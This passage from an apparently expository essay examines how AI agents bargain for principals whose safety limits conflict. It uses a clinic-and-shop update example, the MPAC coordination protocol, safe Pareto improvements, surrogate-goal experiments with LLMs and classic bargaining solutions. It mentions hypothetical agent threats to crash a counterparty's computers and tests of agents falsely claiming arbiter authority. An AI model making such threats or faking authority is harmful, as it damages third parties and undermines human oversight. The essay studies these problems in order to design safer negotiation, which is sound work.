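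This is good evidence for giving the objector a veto when blocking does little harm. But about 70% of participants rated their conflict 1 or 2 on a five-point scale of severity, and most of the photos showed family or friends, who have reasons to be kind to each other that two firms may not have. Taking down a party photo also does much less harm than leaving a security hole open.

The survey also shows that a veto protects only people who use it. Of those unhappy about a photo someone else had uploaded, 96% said nobody had asked them beforehand, and 53% never complained, often because they didn't want to upset anyone. Software that checked each plan against its user's limits could raise such objections automatically, but it would also have to work out who is entitled to object. Of the complaints uploaders described, 23% came from people not in the photo, including a father whose child was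 in it and a man embarrassed by his car's cracked windscreen.

Software can resolve some photo conflicts by splitting the decision. Such and Criado, in *Multiparty Privacy in Social Media*, describe a system that lets each person decide who can see their own face and blurs it for everyone else. This would resolve a photo conflict in the same way that a second copy of the program would resolve the one between the clinic and the shop. However, a blurred photo is less enjoyable to share, and friends may recognise the person anyway.

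Later projects have tried to help people find a compromise. The University of Lausanne reports that its mediator chatbot led social media users to ask for consent and find middle-ground solutions. *PACCART* (2023) tested agents that reach privacy agreements for their users. Among 117 participants, the full version of the agent earned more trust than a basic one from every type of user except "Fundamentalists", who hold the strictest views on privacy. The people most likely to use a veto may therefore be the hardest to win over to negotiated compromise.

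*IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether current LLMs recognise that information belongs to several people and can judge whether sharing it is appropriate. It does not test agents that act on those judgments.

### Why a score cannot replace a veto

Majority voting does badly in these studies partly because votes don't measure how much one person may have to lose. Such and Criado point out in their review that, under majority voting, a photo that seriously violates one person's privacy will be shared if enough of the others want to share it. Designers might hope to avoid this by having each principal score a plan and requiring a high average score.

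Suppose three principals with equal weight score a plan from 0 to 1, where 0 means forbidden. If the scores are 0, 1 and 1, the average is 0.67. The plan fails at a threshold of 0.7 but passes at 0.6, even though one principal has forbidden it.

In general, let the weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ add up to 1. If principal *i* gives a plan 0, the plan scores highest when everyone else gives it 1, and its total is then 1 − wᵢ. A score of 0 from that principal is therefore certain to block the plan only if the threshold *T* satisfies

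*T* > 1 − wᵢ.

Every principal has a veto only if this holds for the one with the smallest weight. With *n* equally weighted principals, the threshold must be above 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three principals, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty.

A threshold that high also blocks plans that nobody has forbidden. With three principals and a threshold of 0.7, a plan that everyone scores at 0.69 fails. The threshold would also have to rise whenever someone joined. At 0.7, each of three principals has a veto, but if a fourth joins with equal weight, nobody has a veto unless the threshold rises above 0.75.

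An average is even less useful in the update case. Dividing each side's gain by 10 gives the clinic a score of (*t* − 2)/10 and the shop a score of (12 − *t*)/10. The average is 0.5 for every *t*, so two days of testing, with a 10% chance of an outage, scores the same as seven days. A threshold of 0.5 or less accepts all eleven plans, and a higher one rejects them all.

Multiplying the scores seems more promising but can still fail to rule out a forbidden plan. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, but a plan can break a party's limit and still bring that party a gain. Five days of testing breaks the clinic's limit, yet gives the clinic a gain of 3. Multiplied by the shop's gain of 7, that makes 21, not far below the 25 for seven days. Zhao and colleagues recommend a product for comparing the sets of solutions that algorithms find, because an average can look good while one party does very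 badly. They also add a penalty for solutions outside the region that all parties accept. For agents choosing a plan, a fixed penalty would have the same weakness as counting an outage as −1,000, because a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh it.

The simple remedy is to apply every principal's limits before scoring any plan, just as an assistant scheduling a meeting discards times when a required attendee is busy before asking which of the remaining times people prefer. In the update case, every plan in the overlap still averages 0.5, so the agents need another way to choose between the shop's 6 and the clinic's 8.

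## What happens when there is no agreement

Whether the clinic's agent can get eight days or has to settle for six depends partly on what each side would have without an agreement. In the original case, each would switch to a substitute that counts as a gain of 0. Suppose the shop finds a cheaper substitute, worth 4.5 to it. It would now reject eight days, which gives it only 4, so the clinic could get seven at most. The shop benefits from the new substitute without using it, even though the program and both limits haven't changed.

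If neither side may act alone, the fallback is often the status quo, and the old program keeps running. A contract can set a different fallback, such as moving both sides to the substitute after ten days of deadlock. A law might require anyone running a program with a known flaw to take it offline. One side can also make the fallback worse for the other through threats. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) includes the fallback in its definition of bargaining. Each AI agent reports what it demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, which could be anything from leaving the disputed resource alone to starting a conflict.

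### When the fallback breaks a limit

Now suppose there is no substitute. If the agents fail to agree, the old program keeps running with the hole open for 30 days, until its maker withdraws it. Assume the clinic likes this outcome as much as it liked the substitute, so its gain from *t* days of testing is still *t* − 2. The shop loses a point for every day of exposure, so failure gives it 12 − 30 = −18. Compared with that, its gain from an agreement is 30 − *t*.

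The change weakens the shop's position. The clinic gains 6 from eight days and 4 from six days. If its agent insists on eight and the talks fail with probability *p* as a result, its expected gain is 6(1 − *p*), which is more than 4 as long as *p* is below one in three. In the original case, the shop could also risk up to a one in three chance of failure to get six days. Now the shop gains 24 from six days and 22 from eight, so insisting on six is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in twelve.

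The shop's hard limit makes this worse. Failing to agree would mean thirty days of exposure, far above the eight the limit allows. An agent that applied the limit to failed talks as well as to plans could not walk away from a bad deal, as a party normally can. It would have to accept eight days as soon as the clinic's agent demanded them.

An agent that applied the limit only to plans would have a different problem. If the clinic demanded nine days, the agent would refuse because the limit is eight, and the shop would be exposed for thirty. The shop therefore needs to tell its agent what to do when every available outcome, including no agreement, breaks the limit. Telling it to keep the exposure as short as possible is sensible, but a clinic that knew about this instruction could demand twelve days, and the agent would accept.

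There is a good case that a fair fallback should break nobody's limit. Either side could then refuse a plan without having to accept something it had ruled out, so neither could use the other's fear of reaching no agreement to push it up to its limit. But such a fallback may not exist until someone pays for it, as when the only safe alternative is a new program. Principals could also invent limits to get a fallback they like. For example, the shop might declare that it could never accept a costly substitute, then argue that the only fair fallback was a quick update.

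A fallback can also respect both limits but hurt one side much more than the other. If they switch to a substitute, for example, the clinic might lose an afternoon and the shop a month's sales. So respecting both limits seems a reasonable minimum, but it isn't enough to make a fallback fair. The two sides would do best to agree on the fallback when they first decide to share the program, before either knows whether a delay would help or hurt them.

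### When no plan respects every limit

If the clinic in the original case, with the safe substitute, tightens its limit from 6% to 3%, it needs at least nine days of testing. The shop still allows at most eight, so no testing period satisfies both.

If the agents just report that there is no deal, both principals move to the substitute and gain nothing, even though eight or nine days would have left both better off by their own utilities. A principal who set a hard limit deliberately may accept losing such a deal because of it, but the agents should look for other solutions first.

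The best fallback, where possible, is to give each side its own copy of the program. If the clinic then tested for twelve days and the shop for two, each would gain 10, minus its share of the cost of the second copy. Separation is therefore better than the substitute for any principal whose share is below 10. However, it also ends the benefits of sharing, such as a common set of records, and two firms joined by a pipe or a road may be unable to separate.

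The agents could also add something to the plan that changes the risks. Suppose a temporary firewall could block outside access to the hole from the third day on, but would also block some online orders and so reduce the shop's gain by 4. The agents could then test for twelve days while intruders could reach the hole for only two. The clinic would gain 10 and the shop 12 − 2 − 4 = 6, so both would do better than with eight days and no firewall.

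Whether the plan respects the shop's limit depends on what the shop meant by it. A firewall doesn't repair the hole, and it can fail. If the shop wanted the hole repaired within eight days, the plan breaks the limit, but if it wanted intruders kept out, the plan may be fine. The shop's agent has an incentive to choose the reading that produces a deal, which is a good reason to ask the shop.

The agents can also ask their principals to relax a limit. One more day from the shop or one more percentage point from the clinic would close the gap. Baron and Leshner's interviews showed that people who call something unacceptable whatever the benefit can often think of an exception when asked. But asking rewards whichever principal refuses first. A principal who expects to be asked may also start with a tighter limit than it needs, so that it has something to concede.

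Finally, the two sides can let an arbiter decide. No plan respects both limits, so if the principals let the arbiter choose between eight days and nine, they are agreeing in advance that it may override one of their limits. An arbiter without that power can still help when the conflict rests on a disagreement about facts. If its own tests showed that the chance of an outage after eight days was 3%, both limits would allow eight days.

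### What MPAC does with an unresolved conflict

MPAC, the protocol by Qian and colleagues, combines several of these responses. Each agent announces what it plans to change, ideally before changing it. A coordinator, a program that all the agents connect to, compares the announcements. If two overlap, it sends out a conflict report that lists the agents involved, the type of conflict and its severity. An agent can acknowledge, accept or dispute the report.

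The owners of the conflicting plans can settle the matter themselves or escalate it to a designated arbiter. The coordinator rejects rulings from anyone without the authority to make them, and an agent cannot become the arbiter by claiming the role. If nobody rules before a deadline, the coordinator blocks all changes to the part of the shared work where the plans overlap until there is a ruling. An agent cannot get around the block by leaving out the reference to its original plan, because the coordinator checks which files a change would touch. Certain kinds of conflict must always allow escalation to a human with the power to decide.

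When two programmers disagree, a freeze delays their work. In the update case, freezing the shared program would leave the hole open, and that fallback breaks the shop's limit. The clinic's agent could then pressure the shop just by disputing every report until the deadline approached. A freeze is neutral only if leaving things as they are is safe for everyone. Agents using such a protocol for safety decisions would need to agree beforehand on a safe state to freeze in, such as having the program offline.

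Qian and colleagues tried the protocol in seven demonstrations with Claude models. In one, an agent wanted to fix a security bug while another wanted to tidy the same files. The coordinator reported the overlap, and both agents said separately that the security fix should go first. In another, agents for a father, a mother and a child disagreed about a holiday and settled on a hotel for the second night and camping for the third. In a further demonstration, two agents disputed an overlap until one escalated it, and a third Claude agent, acting as judge, issued a binding ruling.

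These runs show that the messages work and that agents can use them to reach a decision, but not that the decisions are fair. None of the demonstrations involves two hard safety limits that can't both be met. The two coding agents agreed about who should go first, so their conflict was easy to settle.

The protocol also saved time. Three agents reviewed related parts of a code change in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. This was a single run, and the agents without MPAC had to work one after another, so much of the saving comes from working in parallel. Qian and colleagues also wrote 66 tests in which an agent tries to get round the rules, for instance by claiming an authority it doesn't have. But they assume that the coordinator is honest, and leave a full treatment of participants who lie to later work. Two firms that distrust each other would first have to agree on who runs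 the coordinator.

### Commitments that collide

Agents can also end up at the fallback even when their acceptable options overlap, because each has committed to a demand it can't withdraw. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something they both want. Checking what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and then neither can back down. In the update case, the clinic's agent might commit to eight days while the shop's commits to six. Both would then end up with the substitute, even though each would rather accept the other's figure.

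An agent could promise to drop its demand if it turns out to conflict with the other agent's. DiGiovanni doubts that this solves the problem, because the other agent could exploit the promise by demanding more. A hard limit is a commitment too, and the other agent often can't tell whether "at least eight days" is a safety limit or a bargaining position.

A threat is a commitment to make the fallback worse. The agent says that unless it gets its way, it will harm the other side in a way it would otherwise have no reason to. The clinic's agent is not making a threat when it refuses five days of testing. The shop's agent would be making one if it said it would crash the clinic's computers unless it got six days. Carrying out that threat would cost the shop money and cause an outage at the clinic.

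### Making failure cheaper without changing who wins

The obvious remedy for colliding demands is to agree on a fair division in advance, but the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for something that principals could accept without settling that question. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have bargained. If Π(*G*) is the outcome the agents reach in a situation *G*, then a new situation *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement when

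uᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every principal *i*, with certainty.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions send an army to back up the demand, they start a devastating war. The two parliaments can instead instruct their commissions to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands, but nobody dies if both demand the desert.

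The same method works in the update case. Suppose each agent can either insist on its preferred figure or give way, and they settle on seven days if both give way.

| Clinic's agent | Shop's agent | Default result (clinic's gain, shop's gain) | Result under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| insists on 8 | gives way | 8 days (6, 4) | 8 days (6, 4) |
| gives way | insists on 6 | 6 days (4, 6) | 6 days (4, 6) |
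| gives way | gives way | 7 days (5, 5) | 7 days (5, 5) |
| insists on 8 | insists on 6 | substitute (0, 0) | 7 days (5, 5), but both agents treat it as (0, 0) |

The final clause in the table, that the agents go on treating a clash as worth 0, matters most because it lets each principal keep whatever its agent would have won. If the agents instead valued a clash at its true worth of 5, insisting would always be the better choice. The clinic's agent would get 6 or 5 by insisting and only 5 or 4 by giving way, as would the shop's. They would clash every time and test for seven days. That may be a decent result, but a clinic that had expected its agent to win eight days would be worse off and would refuse to sign up.

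This assumes that agents never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they bargain the same way in situations with the same structure. Each principal must also make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise the clinic could tell its agent the true value of a clash, and the agent would insist every time. If the shop couldn't read the clinic's instructions, it would have no reason to trust them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies arrangements built from promises that others can check afterwards.

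Even with honest instructions, making failure less harmful may encourage tougher bargaining, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore suggests that a principal should join only if the other side's demands will be the same as if it had stayed out. The two sides may also disagree about how to soften a clash. Six, seven and eight days are all better for both sides than the substitute, but the clinic will want a clash to lead to eight days and the shop will want it to lead to six. This repeats the original dispute, though failing to resolve it now leaves both sides no worse off than they were at the start.

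A method called renegotiation partly deals with failure to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops a version in which agents make their usual demands and turn to a less harmful outcome only if those demands clash. According to DiGiovanni, this leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely, which would guarantee each side a gain of 4 in the update case. The proof relies on assumptions about agents' beliefs about counterparties that opt out. DiGiovanni also wants to rework one of the algorithms because it offers the less harmful outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

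Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often such improvements exist. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, and compared several kinds of commitment. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements considerably more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because money can move gains from one player to the other. The results are calculations on random payoffs and did not involve LLM agents or safety limits.

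They also propose bringing in an outsider. In one of their games, each player loses 9 points in a clash, and every other outcome gives the two of them 6 in total. The players promise that if they would have clashed, they will choose one of the other outcomes instead and hand over the 24 points this saves them. Before playing, they sell the right to receive those points. A buyer who expects this to happen one time in 36 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67 points, which the players split. They keep this payment either way, and because handing over the points leaves them as badly off as a clash would, they have no reason to bargain differently.

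None of these methods creates an overlap between the limits. If the clinic needs nine days and the shop allows eight, no plan can satisfy both. The principals can still make the failure less harmful, for example by agreeing that both will use a substitute if they deadlock, instead of leaving the need unmet.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Caspar Oesterheld came up with it in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) named it. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the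 threat, he makes a harmless metal sphere instead of killing her.

For this to work, Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere, and the new goal must not distract her when nobody is threatening her. Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive as threatening her life was. If it is much less attractive, Bob may punish her for the change, and if it is more attractive, she invites extra extortion. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is.

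*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. The researchers prepared 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the first. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

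They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired answers. The third split the task into three separate requests: decide whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. Because the model answers the last request without seeing any mention of burning money, it can't reason that the threat is harmless. The fourth added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

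Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. To test for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn although nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's choices. The three-step method changed them least, by at most about 1 to 5% depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the simple prompt by slightly over 5% when the model could reason before answering and more than 10% when it couldn't. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

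The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far behind current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of what agents would do today. Some models never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, so the researchers had to add instructions to get usable behaviour. The setting was also simple, because the model could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent could make a counteroffer or call the police. And the experiments tested responses to threats, not conflicts between safety limits.

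They also had no live opponent. If an agent treats the real threat and the harmless surrogate alike, an opponent has no reason to prefer the surrogate. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent slightly more willing to give in to the surrogate threat, so that the opponent gains by switching. If the clinic's agent had a surrogate goal, the shop's agent could threaten to burn the money that an attack on the clinic's computers would cost. The clinic's agent might still cut testing from eight days to its limit of six. If it refused and the shop went ahead, the shop would lose its money and the clinic's computers would keep running.

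## The Nash bargaining solution and its rivals

Even after the clinic and the shop know which plans their limits permit and what will happen if they fail to agree, their agents must choose between six, seven and eight days of testing. Seven is the obvious compromise, and the three best-known rules in bargaining theory all give that answer. But the rules rest on different reasoning, and their answers can differ by more than a day when only one side has a limit.

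*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) represents a negotiation between two people as a graph. Each person's utility is zero at the fallback, and each available plan is a point whose coordinates are the two people's gains. In the update case, two days of testing is the point (0, 10), seven days is (5, 5) and twelve days is (10, 0), so the plans lie on a straight line. Lotteries with some chance of ending in the substitute, which is (0, 0), fill in the triangle below the line. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one point from any set of this kind.

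Nash meant his rule to predict what two rational, equally skilled bargainers would agree on if they knew each other's preferences. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that the rule can also serve as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's ruling. An assumption that makes sense for one purpose may not make sense for the other. Equal skill, for instance, is a doubtful assumption when predicting what two agents built by different companies will agree on, but an arbitrator has good reason to ignore differences in skill.

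### Four axioms and a product

Write *S* for the set of available pairs of gains (*x*₁, *x*₂), and *f*(*S*) for the pair that the rule selects. Nash's proof uses four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: no pair (*y*₁, *y*₂) in *S* is better for both sides than *f*(*S*).
- Symmetry: if swapping the two sides' gains leaves *S* unchanged, then *f*(*S*) = (*c*, *c*) for some number *c*.
- Scale invariance: if one side multiplies all its utilities by a positive number *k*, its gain in *f*(*S*) is also multiplied by *k*, and the selected plan stays the same.
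- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if *T* is a part of *S* that contains *f*(*S*), then *f*(*T*) = *f*(*S*).

Scale invariance follows because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Under the last axiom, removing plans the rule did not select should not change which plan it selects.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and it selects the pair with the largest product *x*₁*x*₂. To prove this, take the pair in *S* with the largest product and rescale both sides' utilities so that it becomes (1, 1). No pair in *S* can now add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, and call it (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*), with *a* + *b* above 0. A lottery that gave this pair with a small probability ε, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have the product

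(1 + ε*a*)(1 + ε*b*) = 1 + ε(*a* + *b*) + ε²*ab*,

which is more than 1 when ε is small enough. That contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the pair with the largest product.

So *S* fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the rule must select (1, 1) from the larger set. Since (1, 1) is also in *S*, the rule must select it from *S* too, by the last axiom. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the original pair.

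For the update case, the product is

(*t* − 2)(12 − *t*) = 25 − (*t* − 7)²,

which is largest at *t* = 7. Six and eight days each give 24. Because the efficient plans form a symmetric line, efficiency and symmetry would have given seven days on their own. The other two axioms matter when the set is lopsided.

Without the symmetry axiom, the other three axioms also allow solutions that maximize a weighted product, *x*₁ʷ*x*₂¹⁻ʷ, where *w*, between 0 and 1, represents the first side's bargaining power. If the clinic's power is *w*, the weighted solution to the update case is 2 + 10*w* days.

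### Equal fractions and equal gains

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule based on each side's best possible gain. Let *b*₁ be the most the first side could gain without leaving the second worse off than the fallback, and define *b*₂ in the same way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient pair for which

*x*₁ / *b*₁ = *x*₂ / *b*₂.

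In the update case, each side's best gain is 10, so seven days gives each side half of that. Kalai's equal-gains solution (1977) is the efficient pair with *x*₁ = *x*₂, which is again seven days.

The three solutions give different results in one of Nash's examples. Bill and Jack barter household objects without money, and each object has a utility for each man. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The most Bill could gain without making Jack worse off is 18, and the most Jack could gain without making Bill worse off is 8.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each man about 62% of his maximum, or 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. They can reach it by making the same trade but drawing lots for the knife, with a 14% chance that Jack keeps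 it. The equal-gains solution raises that chance to 87.5%, and each man gains 6.75.

The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, but this doesn't show that giving Jack a high chance of keeping it is wasteful. Nash calls the two utility scales arbitrary, and tripling all of Jack's numbers would make the knife worth 6 to both.

The equal-gains solution violates scale invariance. Suppose the shop doubles all its utilities, so that its gain from *t* days is 24 − 2*t*. The other two rules still give seven days, but equal gains now requires *t* − 2 = 24 − 2*t*, which gives about 8.67 days, so the shop loses more than a day and a half by changing units. Agents can use this rule only if their principals have agreed on a common unit, such as money.

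The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps scale invariance but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party should not end up worse off when new plans become available and the other side's best possible gain stays the same.

The Nash solution can break this axiom. Suppose two firms can each gain 7, or either can gain 10 while the other gains nothing, and they can also draw lots between these plans. All three rules give them 7 each. A new plan then becomes available that gives the first firm 10 and the second 6. For any given gain to the first firm, the second can now gain at least as much as before, and usually more. But the Nash solution moves to the new plan, because the product of the two gains is 60 there instead of 49, and the second firm's gain falls from 7 to 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both firms about 7.14.

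The Nash axioms don't permit comparing utilities across firms, so a defender of the solution can't justify this result by pointing out that the first firm gains 3 while the second loses only 1. The second firm might reasonably ask why better opportunities should make it worse off.

### Constraint or fallback

Without the shop's limit, only the clinic's requirement of at least six days remains. Encoded literally, it is a constraint that removes the shorter plans and leaves everything else unchanged. Seven days is still available and still has the largest product, so the Nash solution stays the same. The equal-gains solution also stays the same.

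The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves because the shop's best possible gain has fallen from 10, at two days, to 6, at six days. The clinic's best is still 10. Solving

(*t* − 2) / 10 = (12 − *t*) / 6

gives *t* = 8.25, so testing lasts eight days and six hours. Each side gets 62.5% of its best gain, but the clinic's gain has risen from 5 to 6.25 and the shop's has fallen to 3.75.

A programmer might instead encode the limit as a fallback. The clinic's agent refuses anything shorter than six days, and six days is worth 4 to the clinic, so the programmer would enter 4 as what the clinic gets without a deal. The clinic's gain then becomes *t* − 6, and the product (*t* − 6)(12 − *t*) is largest at nine days. The other two rules also give nine days. Compared with what they would actually get without a deal, the clinic gains 7 and the shop gains 3.

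The two encodings are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. A car seller who says "nothing below $12,000" may have another buyer willing to pay $12,000, in which case the figure is a fallback. The clinic has no outside option as good as six days of testing. If the talks fail, it gets the substitute, which is worth 0, so the fallback encoding credits it with 4 points it doesn't have. If both agents use the Nash solution but only the clinic's agent encodes the limit as a fallback, one will calculate nine days and the other seven, and each will treat the other's answer as an error.

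A constraint can also move the Nash solution if it rules out the plan the rule would have selected. Suppose the clinic demands at least eight days. The Nash solution is then exactly eight days, where the product of the gains is 24, the largest still available. The shop's best gain falls to 4, which raises the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 9.14 days.

The equal-gains solution has no exact answer here, because every permitted plan gives the clinic at least 6 points and the shop at most 4. Kıbrıs's formula maximizes the smaller gain, which leads to eight days. To make the gains exactly equal, the clinic would have to discard 2 of its 6 points, or both sides would have to abandon the agreement and use the substitute.

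| Limit and encoding | Nash | Equal gains | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Clinic's "at least 6", as a constraint | 7 | 7 | 8.25 |
| Clinic's "at least 6", as a fallback | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Clinic's "at least 8", as a constraint | 8 | 8 (smaller gain as large as possible) | 9.14 |
| Both original limits (6 to 8), as constraints | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With both original limits, each side's best gain happens to be 6 and the set is symmetric again, so the three rules agree. If the clinic tightened its limit from six days to seven, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would rise to about 7.45 while the other two stayed at 7.

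Side payments would remove most of these differences. If the clinic must have eight days, it could pay the shop an amount worth 1 point to each of them, and both would gain 5. Nash notes that when both sides value money the same way, his solution maximises the total gain and gives each the same profit. Every testing period in the update case has a total gain of 10, so with unrestricted payments all three rules would give each side 5 under any of the constraints in the table. The clinic's limit would affect how long they test and who pays whom, but not how much each side gains. The fallback encoding would still favour the clinic.

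### Whether forbidden plans should count

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the deal should not change when the clinic forbids plans that nobody was going to choose. Nash defended this axiom as an agreement that rational bargainers would be willing to make. If the clinic and the shop both consider seven days fair when they could choose anything from two to twelve, they should be willing to promise not to pursue any plan under six. Keeping that promise would leave them with the same plans to choose from as the clinic's limit does.

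*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes an objection by the economist William Thomson: if the options that disappear are mainly those that favour one party, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Before the limit, seven days gave each side half of its best gain. After the limit, seven days still gives the clinic half, but it gives the shop five-sixths. By this reasoning, the shop should accept somewhat less.

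Thomson's objection seems reasonable when nobody caused the loss. If no testing firm could deliver results in under six days, the shop would have worse prospects than it thought. But when the clinic has ruled out the short plans, moving the deal towards longer testing rewards the clinic for its refusal. None of the three rules can distinguish these cases, because they use only the set of possible gains and the fallback. Kıbrıs calls this feature welfarism and reports that critics have objected to it.

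The clinic can reasonably reply that two days of testing would expose it to a 10% chance of an outage, which the shop was never entitled to impose. If so, the shop should never have counted on gaining 10, and 6 is the right figure. But the clinic's own best gain of 10 depends on leaving the hole open for twelve days, a plan that gives the shop nothing. It is odd to disregard the shop's most one-sided plan and count the clinic's in full just because only the clinic issued a prohibition.

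The axiom also has a practical advantage when agents negotiate. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a principal can improve its deal by forbidding plans that it already expected to avoid, which gives it a reason to invent limits. The Nash solution removes that incentive when a limit leaves the selected plan available, but not when the limit rules that plan out. If the clinic demands eight days, for example, the Nash solution moves from seven days to eight, whether or not the demand is sincere.

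One can reject the axiom and still accept the Nash solution. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that, given the other axioms, a condition called multilateral stability can replace it. Roughly, if some members of a group accept their shares and step aside, the rule should give the remaining members the same shares as before. This condition compares groups of different sizes, so it is of little help to two agents who are only asking whether a forbidden plan should count.

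Nakada and Nakamura weaken the axiom instead. They consider cases where a rule must balance several criteria, such as efficiency and equity, and some plans can't be ranked against each other. The resulting rules may select a range of plans, which always includes one that some weighted Nash solution would choose. In the update case, suppose the agents can agree only that the clinic's bargaining power is between 0.4 and 0.6. One such rule discards a plan if another has a larger weighted product for every weight in that range. This leaves six to eight days, which happens to be the overlap between the two hard limits. The agents would still need another way to choose a plan from those that remain.

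### When the agents may not draw lots

Nash's proof relies on the fact that if two plans are available, so is a lottery between them, which gives each side the average of its gains, weighted by the probabilities. This makes the set of gains convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who can't decide between the park and the cinema and agree to toss a coin. If the clinic and the shop could test only for whole days, they could get the gains of 8.25 days from a lottery with a 75% chance of eight days and a 25% chance of nine.

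A simple ceiling on risk still allows such draws, because if every plan in the draw has an outage chance of at most 6%, so does the draw as a whole. But one hard limit can rule out a plan that lies between two permitted ones, and another can rule out a draw between those two. Suppose the seventh day is a Sunday, and the clinic forbids updates on Sundays because nobody is on call. If the agents must choose whole days, six and eight are still within the original limits, and both have a product of 24. A coin toss between them would give each side an expected gain of 5, for a product of 25. If the clinic also forbids leaving a decision about patients to chance, the Nash solution has two answers.

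This is common when a set is not convex. *Proportional Nash solutions*, a paper on such sets, uses a procedure based on the Kalai–Smorodinsky idea to exclude some of the Nash solution's answers. The procedure is unlikely to help in the Sunday case, since the two plans are mirror images and each side's best possible gain is the same. The agents would need a rule that treats the sides differently, such as one that lets them take turns over successive updates.

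The other axioms also become harder to satisfy. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) gives the case of three possible pairs of gains: (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The set is symmetric, so Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal gains, but the only equal pair gives both sides nothing. Theorists usually weaken the axiom so that a rule may return both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1).

In another of Peitler's cases, either side can gain up to 1, but at least one of them must gain no more than some figure, say 0.4. Without lotteries, the Nash solution gives one side 1 and the other 0.4 but doesn't determine which side gets more, while a standard version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides 0.4. With lotteries, both rules give each side an expected 0.7, so allowing lotteries can make more difference than the choice of rule.

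How the clinic interprets its limit can have the same effect. Take the earlier example with a 5% limit and testing in blocks of six or eight days. If every plan that a draw could select must meet the limit, only eight days is allowed, and the clinic gains 6 and the shop 4. If only the overall chance must meet the limit, a fair coin toss between six and eight days is also allowed. The Nash solution selects the coin toss, which gives each side an expected gain of 5, so the clinic does better under the stricter reading.

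Peitler argues that a rational group should never strictly prefer a coin toss to both possible results. The group's utility from the toss would be the average of its utilities from the two results, and an average can't exceed both numbers. People may still like a public toss because they value being treated equally, but Peitler regards that as a benefit of the procedure that should be counted separately. The argument is stronger for an arbitrator than for two agents with separate principals. The clinic and the shop are not one decision-maker, and each may accept a toss because it would refuse to lose outright.

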